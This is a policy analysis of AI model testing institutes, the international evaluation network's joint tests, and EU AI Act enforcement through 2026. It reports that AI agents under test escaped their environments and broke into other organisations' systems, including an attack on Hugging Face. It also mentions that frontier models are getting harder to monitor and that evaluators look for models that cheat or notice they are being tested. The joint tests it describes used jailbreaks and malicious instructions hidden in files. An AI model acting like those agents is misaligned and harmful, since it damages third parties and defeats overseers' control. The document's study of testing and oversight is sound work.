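The memorandum seems to survive, but the institutes may not be acting on it. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that they "technically" had an agreement to share research and model testing. Two months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Cairncross had reportedly been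 helping to manage CAISI since the spring. If joint testing had been routine, the two institutes could have examined the models together.

Britain's agreement with Canada looks healthier. The two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on frontier models, along with possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. British ministers say they still work closely with Washington on testing, but CAISI's assessments are out of public view, so it is hard to know whether that work includes joint tests.

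### Access that others can withdraw

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that UK AISI's whole way of working is under threat. They think highly of the institute, which they say has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. But it relies on developers' goodwill, which they no longer consider certain. Their main evidence is the White House request. Access returned after 17 days, but they think UK AISI can't take it for granted again.

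The 17 days run from Politico's first report, on 24 September, to the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The gap may have been longer for at least one model, because the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the loss of access was never total. By mid-October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, was confident that access would continue but said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

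The pressure came from the companies' own government, so the episode doesn't quite show that their goodwill ran out. UK AISI needs Washington's permission as well as the companies'. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are right that only legislation could let it compel testing, but a British law would deal mainly with the companies. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU lets the European Commission demand access to models on the EU market. That would have given Britain little hold over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there. British law could also require a company to hand over a model that Washington had asked it to withhold.

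Defenders of the voluntary system reply, reasonably, that consent gets testers more than a legal order would. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" with letting UK AISI test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. Defenders also point to speed. NIST says it drafted its agreements to allow rapid responses, and UK AISI reported on a newer Mythos Preview within about a month of the first. Trust also affects the kind of access testers get, because developers hand over unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards off. UK AISI has also recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who know how such models work. A company under compulsion might supply only the minimum and leave the testers to work out the rest.

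This explains why the institutes have learned so much with so little power, but it is a weaker argument against giving them any. A legal duty to share models could set a minimum while companies continued to offer more, and it would matter most for a developer that had something to hide. Voluntary agreements also do not cover companies that never sign one. An institute can test those companies' models only after they are released to the public, and cannot test the ones kept inside the company.

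Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make UK AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems, with Inspect as the common tool, and to research verification and ways to trace what AI agents do. The institute could continue this work through another interruption in early access. But it would lose the weeks or months of warning that early access gives, and British hospitals, banks and government departments would learn what a new model could do no sooner than everyone else.

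## The international network of institutes: joint tests and common methods

The British and American institutes also belong to the Network, through which nine countries and the EU have compared testing methods since November 2024. By July 2025 its members had run three joint tests. These dealt with how to test a model rather than whether a particular model was safe. The first showed that competent institutes can get quite different scores from the same model, which matters for any regime that would rely on their results.

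### Ten members and no treaty

Gina Raimondo announced the Network at the Seoul summit, according to TIME, and the US government hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Seoul statement of intent and were also potential members, but Kenya took the last spot, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members were the same in July 2026.

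No treaty created the Network, and it has no common budget and no power over companies or its own members. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch came with more than $11 million, but this money was only for research on AI-generated content.

Members seem to decide by consensus. After they met in San Diego in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which they agreed and five open questions, including how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be, which attendees couldn't agree on. Since that meeting, Britain has coordinated the Network, which means leading the drafting of common guidance.

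The members are different kinds of body. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called them "technical organisations" in its mission statement, and the founders included "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. The EU is represented by a regulator, the AI Office. Australia drew on outside researchers for a joint test in early 2025, including some from Data61, part of its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The mixture is a little awkward, since CAISI's tasks include resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and one of its partners is a foreign regulator.

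It also limits what members can share. A company that lends UK AISI an unreleased model might not want the findings to reach an authority that can fine it. The joint tests mostly avoided this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Joint test | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a benchmark in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
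| Language test, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity tasks for Mistral Large | Singapore, with reruns by Australia and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Agent test, July 2025 | Two models for fraud and data leaks, two others for cybersecurity, all unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking challenges | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for cybersecurity |

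### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They knew that the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. They wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same answers, and at first they didn't. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

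| Institute | School maths, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The maths gap came from differences in the teams' software, which they found by comparing code and logs. The software extracted answers from the model's text differently and allowed it different amounts of space to reason. The prompts were similar: all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States used the same examples. After the teams fixed the software differences, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

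On the reading test, the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) differed by more than nine points because the teams had chosen to prompt the model differently. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, while the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions. Debugging could not close the gap because no team had made a mistake.

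This kind of gap is the more serious problem for the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. If a company had promised to act when a model scored 80, it would have had to act on the American result but not on the British one. Reading comprehension isn't dangerous, but testers also have to choose how hard to try when they measure hacking skills.

Politics already threatened the network's work. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) describes worries about the future of the American institute and Britain's apparent move away from compulsory testing.

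### Testing in ten languages

In the language test, members examined whether a model's safeguards hold outside English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Another model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages then checked the grades.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, but does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, although English did worse than some other languages on privacy. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

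The automatic grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. Each language had only one full run and few human graders, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But this type of error matters because large evaluations depend on automatic grading.

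Local knowledge also mattered in the tests. Canadian staff who checked the Cantonese answers found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a useful test in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

The cybersecurity part of the joint test used a public set of hacking tasks and a French one, with Japanese and Korean translations. The United States contributed advice and analysis, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Agreeing on prompts beforehand saved much of the time that had gone into reconciling results in the pilot.

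### Testing agents

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions with little supervision. In the July 2025 exercise, some tasks asked agents to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something harmless, but hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page or left room for a careless mistake, such as posting a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders passed one model on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%.

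These figures mix dangerous actions with incompetence. On some harmless tasks, an agent that couldn't operate its tools failed just like one that did something dangerous, and in English roughly 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such breakdowns. Incompetence could also make a model look safe. Canadian testers found that attackers had less success with hidden instructions in Farsi, and suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. Automatic grading was also less reliable than in the language test. Depending on the language, the two grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks.

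For the cybersecurity part, UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia varied the settings for two open models to see which settings affected the results. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, while most settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes.

Faults in the test environment were a bigger worry. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task named the wrong file, which made four attempts out of ten fail. The write-up is also inconsistent about which model does worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes output more random. It is Model E in the main analysis but Model F in the list of key findings, so a reader who wanted to reuse the result would have to go back to the data.

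The United States did not take part in the agent test, but the testers used CAISI's software for one of the benchmarks. The Network was working even where a member was absent, if the standard is whether one institution uses what another produces.

### A new name and a first common guide

At the San Diego meeting, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the speed of AI development.

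The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, and covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It advises evaluators to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check whether a benchmark measures this, whether it is too easy, and whether the model may have seen the questions in training.

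The members' most specific advice concerns tuning. Testers often adjust prompts to improve a model's performance, and if they tune on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score can come out too high. The members suggest using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the final run. They call this a rule of thumb, and it is hard to apply to small benchmarks, since a set of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score.

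Other advice from the joint tests is that evaluators should record the model version, provider and settings, keep full logs, compare automatic graders with human ones, and start with small runs to catch faults. They should also look for models that cheat or show that they have noticed they are being tested.

This would have made Singapore's low maths score easier to trace but wouldn't have removed the gap in the reading scores. The members want everyone to score answers the same way, but they let evaluators choose prompts to suit the purpose of the test. So two evaluators could follow the guidance and still report scores of 73 and 83 for the same model, though a reader could see why.

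The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, or the interpretation of results. These exclusions include much of what matters for frontier risk, such as the simulated network attacks that UK AISI ran with Mythos Preview. The members say many of the practices also suit agents, and they refer readers elsewhere for the rest.

They also leave open some questions on the guidance's subject, such as whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and how to detect that a model has recognised a test without saying so.

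The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes members' attempts to answer some of the earlier questions. France's institute suggests that evaluators short of resources first ask which decision a test will inform, then run light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone misuse a model. The members planned to work on agents next.

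The guidance builds on a document by NIST and recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as testing software. It also cites a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing logs, so some British-American cooperation on methods has continued. The guidance's link to EU law is weaker. A footnote notes that the Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but following the guidance does not count as proof of either.

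### Why the members dropped "safety"

The Network dropped "safety" from its name, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). One explanation is American pressure. The United States had already removed the word from its own institute's name, and it then did not take part in the agent test. It was more visible after the Network changed its name, and NIST announced the San Diego results under the new name in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. If so, dropping the word to keep the country with most of the leading developers in the Network would have been a reasonable compromise.

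The evidence for such a bargain is only circumstantial. Britain, the new coordinator, had its own reason to like the change, since it had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name even earlier. Canada, Singapore and South Korea kept the word in theirs.

The other explanation, which fits the testing better, is that the new name describes what the institutes can do together. The pilot's organisers said in 2024 that they were not trying to produce "novel or safety-oriented results", and the organisers of the language test warned readers not to treat its results as a sign that a model was fit for release. The members were already comparing measurements under the old name, and the 2026 guidance continues that work.

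It doesn't fully account for the change in ambition. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members seek consensus on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Such a consensus might have given outsiders a common standard for judging whether a company's thresholds were adequate. The 2026 guidance instead supports "trusted adoption" of AI and does not help anyone decide when a capability is too dangerous. The Network had not answered that question before it changed its name, and fewer people will now expect it to.

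### China and the agreements between pairs

Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted China's absence from the Network. Since February 2025, China has had a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a coalition of universities, laboratories and research bodies rather than a single government agency. Its structure need not rule it out, since the Network already accepts several kinds of office. The political obstacles are probably greater, because members share broadly similar values and the United States treats China as its main rival in AI.

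Secrecy is a weak reason to exclude China from work on basic methods, since the members publish their guidance, but a stronger one when testers discuss how to make a model reveal skills in hacking or biological weapons. Exclusion also has drawbacks. Network members can download and test open models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, but they don't learn through the Network what Chinese testers found before release. Chinese evaluators also have less reason to adopt the common methods, because they have no part in writing them.

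Some members work more closely in pairs. Britain and Canada, for example, formed a partnership in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. The Cabinet Office says it includes technical exchanges and work on security standards that both countries could recognise. It also says that sensitive reports may go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network would struggle to handle such reports, because six of its ten members are outside the Five Eyes.

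South Korea and Singapore have gone further in joint testing. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), published in January, describes how the two countries' institutes tested whether agents could do office work without revealing sensitive data. They used 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, and looked for five kinds of leak, including failures to recognise a password as sensitive or to distinguish colleagues from outsiders. The tasks were closer to real work than those in the Network's agent test, whose organisers had asked for more realism. Other members can reuse the design because the two institutes published it, but they are unlikely to be able to reuse anything that Britain and Canada exchange through intelligence channels.

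## The EU AI Act: binding rules for general-purpose models

The institutes can agree on how to measure a model, but they cannot make a developer hand one over or change it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require either for models on the EU market. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By December it had used only the mildest of those powers, which is to demand information.

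### The Act in outline

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, the finished products that people use. It bans a few uses and leaves many alone. Systems with high-risk purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, will need risk management, documentation and human oversight, and chatbot providers have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers the general-purpose models inside many of these products, and the Commission's AI Office enforces it. The office also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So OpenAI answers to the AI Office for both its models and ChatGPT, whereas a German company that builds a product on an OpenAI model normally answers to a German authority.

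### Which models the rules cover

Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products, whether the company sells access to it or gives it away. "A wide range" is hard to measure, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

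Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 of these operations a second, would reach the threshold in a little under twelve days.

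The threshold is easy to apply, because a developer knows how much computing it has used before it knows what the model can do. But it is crude, because better training methods can make a small model as capable as a larger one. The Act allows for errors in both directions. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on test results, the number of users or the tools the model can operate. It must publish a list of all the models in the group.

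It is less clear when a model first comes under the rules. The definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, and Article 2 excludes such work from the whole Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules would start to apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

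This reading treats an escape much like a release, but no clause in the Act plainly does so. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and in its own guidelines, under which a model's life begins with its main training run. It remains uncertain whether either applies to a model that the company never releases, and a court may have to decide.

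The release date also affects when a model must comply. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2027, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

### What every provider owes

Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work mined for training data. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

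The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and information on use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid documenting a frontier model by releasing it as open source.

Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documents and deals with the AI Office. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, this gives the Commission a contact within its jurisdiction.

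These duties all concern information and copyright, so a provider could meet them with a dangerous model as long as it documented the danger.

### The added duties for systemic risk

Article 55 goes further for the most capable models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* has the full text, which adds four duties.

First, the provider must test its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Second, it must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model. Third, it must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. Fourth, it must adequately secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, since a thief who copies the weights can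 remove the safeguards.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the duties in Article 55 are legally binding, and a company cannot withdraw from them while it stays in the EU market. But they are less specific than some of the Seoul clauses. The Act does not define "adequate" cybersecurity or limit how much risk a provider may leave in place, so an outsider would struggle to tell from Article 55 alone whether a company had broken it.

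### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies most of the detail missing from the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, more than a thousand people and organisations contributed, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

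Signatories can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance only until Europe's standards bodies produce a harmonised standard. That standard would give more protection, because a provider that followed it would be legally presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither has the same duties as a signatory but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission judges whether those means are adequate, and the provider has less idea than a signatory of what the Commission will accept. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

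The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all three chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its copyright and transparency duties. It called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

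The Code requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but Article 55 of the Act does not mention outside experts. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough tests by its own staff were an adequate alternative. However, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges these providers to use outside testers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

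### From the Seoul commitments to legal evidence

Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up codes. The safety chapter follows those approaches fairly closely. Like the Seoul text, it centres on a safety framework that the company writes itself.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety and security chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Write one and give the AI Office the full text |
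| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them, ties them to what a model can do and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Going ahead | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk stays above the threshold | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable; otherwise restrict, withdraw or hold back the model |
| Outside evaluators | The company says how they take part, "if at all" | The company must use them, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or no qualified evaluator is available |
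| Reporting | Report publicly, with exceptions | Send the AI Office a report on each model around its release; publish summaries where this helps to reduce risk |
| Incidents | No clause | Report serious incidents by fixed deadlines |

The Code's use of the frameworks promised in Seoul is the clearest case so far of one part of the international arrangements building on another. A company that wrote a framework for the Paris deadline already had a first draft of its main document under the Code. In Seoul, companies promised to explain themselves to the public, which could only criticise them, but the document under the Code goes to the AI Office, which can question signatories, and the Commission can fine them.

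The Code adopted the design of the Seoul commitments, but signing those commitments has no legal effect in the EU, and a framework that satisfies them may fall short of the Code. Companies also still set their own thresholds. But a signatory of the Code such as Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause, must at least explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk of a particular model acceptable, and pointing to its competitors' behaviour may not be enough.

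### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into numbers of days. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
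| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until an incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

If an agent breaks into another company's server on 1 March and the developer discovers this on 20 March, the first report is due on 25 March, more than three weeks after the break-in. The deadline could hardly run from before the discovery, since developers cannot report what they do not know about, but this gives a developer with poor monitoring more time than a careful one.

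Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point to other gaps that an earlier comparison of the EU's incident rules with California's had identified. Developers have no duty to report near misses, and no mechanism adds up related incidents that are each too small to report. A regulator might therefore miss the pattern of minor failures that often comes before a major one.

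### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The Commission has four main powers over the providers of general-purpose models, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check a provider's compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

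If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts appointed by the Commission in June 2026. It can hire outside experts to carry out the evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can request access to the model through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to a model) or by other means, including source code. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedures for these evaluations on 20 July.

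Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from a provider, which risks a fine if it ignores the request. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer binding, turning a voluntary commitment into a legal duty.

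The last power is to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

| Provider | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
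|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| At the crossover | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| Large | €13 billion | €390 million | €390 million | 3% |

The large provider is about the size of OpenAI in 2025. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* put OpenAI's maximum fine at just under €400 million, based on that year's figures.

In theory the rule is far harsher on small providers. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, gives small companies the lower of two maximums, but Article 101 has no such provision. The Commission must make a fine proportionate to the gravity and length of the breach, so it would be unlikely to fine a start-up three quarters of its turnover. For a large company, 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. Losing access to the European market for even a month could easily cost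 more, so a company might take an order to withdraw a model more seriously than a fine.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission used its powers within weeks. Euractiv's *EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices* reported the first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until the requests.

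One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a sufficient summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler notes that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". Article 101 nevertheless allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

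The Commission's tone hardened in September, after several developers had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) observed that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before. It does not seem to have been close to ordering one, since ZDFheute reported that Brussels was not discussing such steps.

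The next requests went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered them on 14 October, but according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen described specific questions sent to both companies on 6 November, so there may have been two rounds. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, records that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

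Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, part of the problem is the companies' monitoring, and a stricter reporting deadline would not help.

In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though the decision could slip to January. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission had not publicly announced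 a model evaluation under Article 92 or imposed a fine. A full procedure usually takes months or years, so this is not especially slow by its standards.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect in July 2026. It delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but not its rules for general-purpose models, though many news reports describe the Act itself as delayed.

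| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
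| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The Commission argued that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in putting the Act into practice. One was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes, but the final law sets fixed dates.

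The Omnibus also added rules, including a ban on non-consensual AI-generated sexual images. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, which is higher than the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Critics take the delays as a sign of what may happen to the rest of the Act. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the EU has repeatedly postponed the Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. The dates for general-purpose models have held so far, although in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. But fining OpenAI might require the Commission to confront the American government,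 which it did not have to do when it postponed rules for hiring software.

### Whether the Act uses the institutes' tests

The Act does not mention UK AISI, CAISI or the Network, and no article gives their findings legal weight. The AI Office evaluates models using its own staff or experts it appoints. A provider can submit an institute's findings as part of its evidence under Article 55, and the AI Office can take them into account, but neither has to.

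Sharing confidential results would also be awkward. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so they probably do not qualify. The AI Office's place in the Network gives it a say in common methods, which may shape what counts as "state of the art" under Article 55. This indirect use of the Network's work would be valuable, but the Commission has not committed to it.

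ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has begun testing the most important models, according to ZDFheute, but it took months to gain access because the United States had temporarily stopped exports. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The EU has stronger legal powers than Britain, which cannot require a company to hand over a model, but those powers are less effective when the company's own government forbids it to do so.

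### Staffing, self-assessment and the burden on providers

A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher interviewed by ZDFheute, also thinks the responsible unit needs many more people and more technical knowledge.

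Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission's AI Office was hiring as its duties grew. The Office also has the Scientific Panel and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems. These additions are useful, but panel members are advisers and probably contribute more expertise than working hours. The Office needs staff to read replies from more than 30 companies, and would need them to run even one serious evaluation of a frontier model.

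More staff would not fully answer the criticism of self-assessment, because the provider tests its own model, sets its own thresholds and writes the report that the AI Office reads. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained in an open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims independently, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

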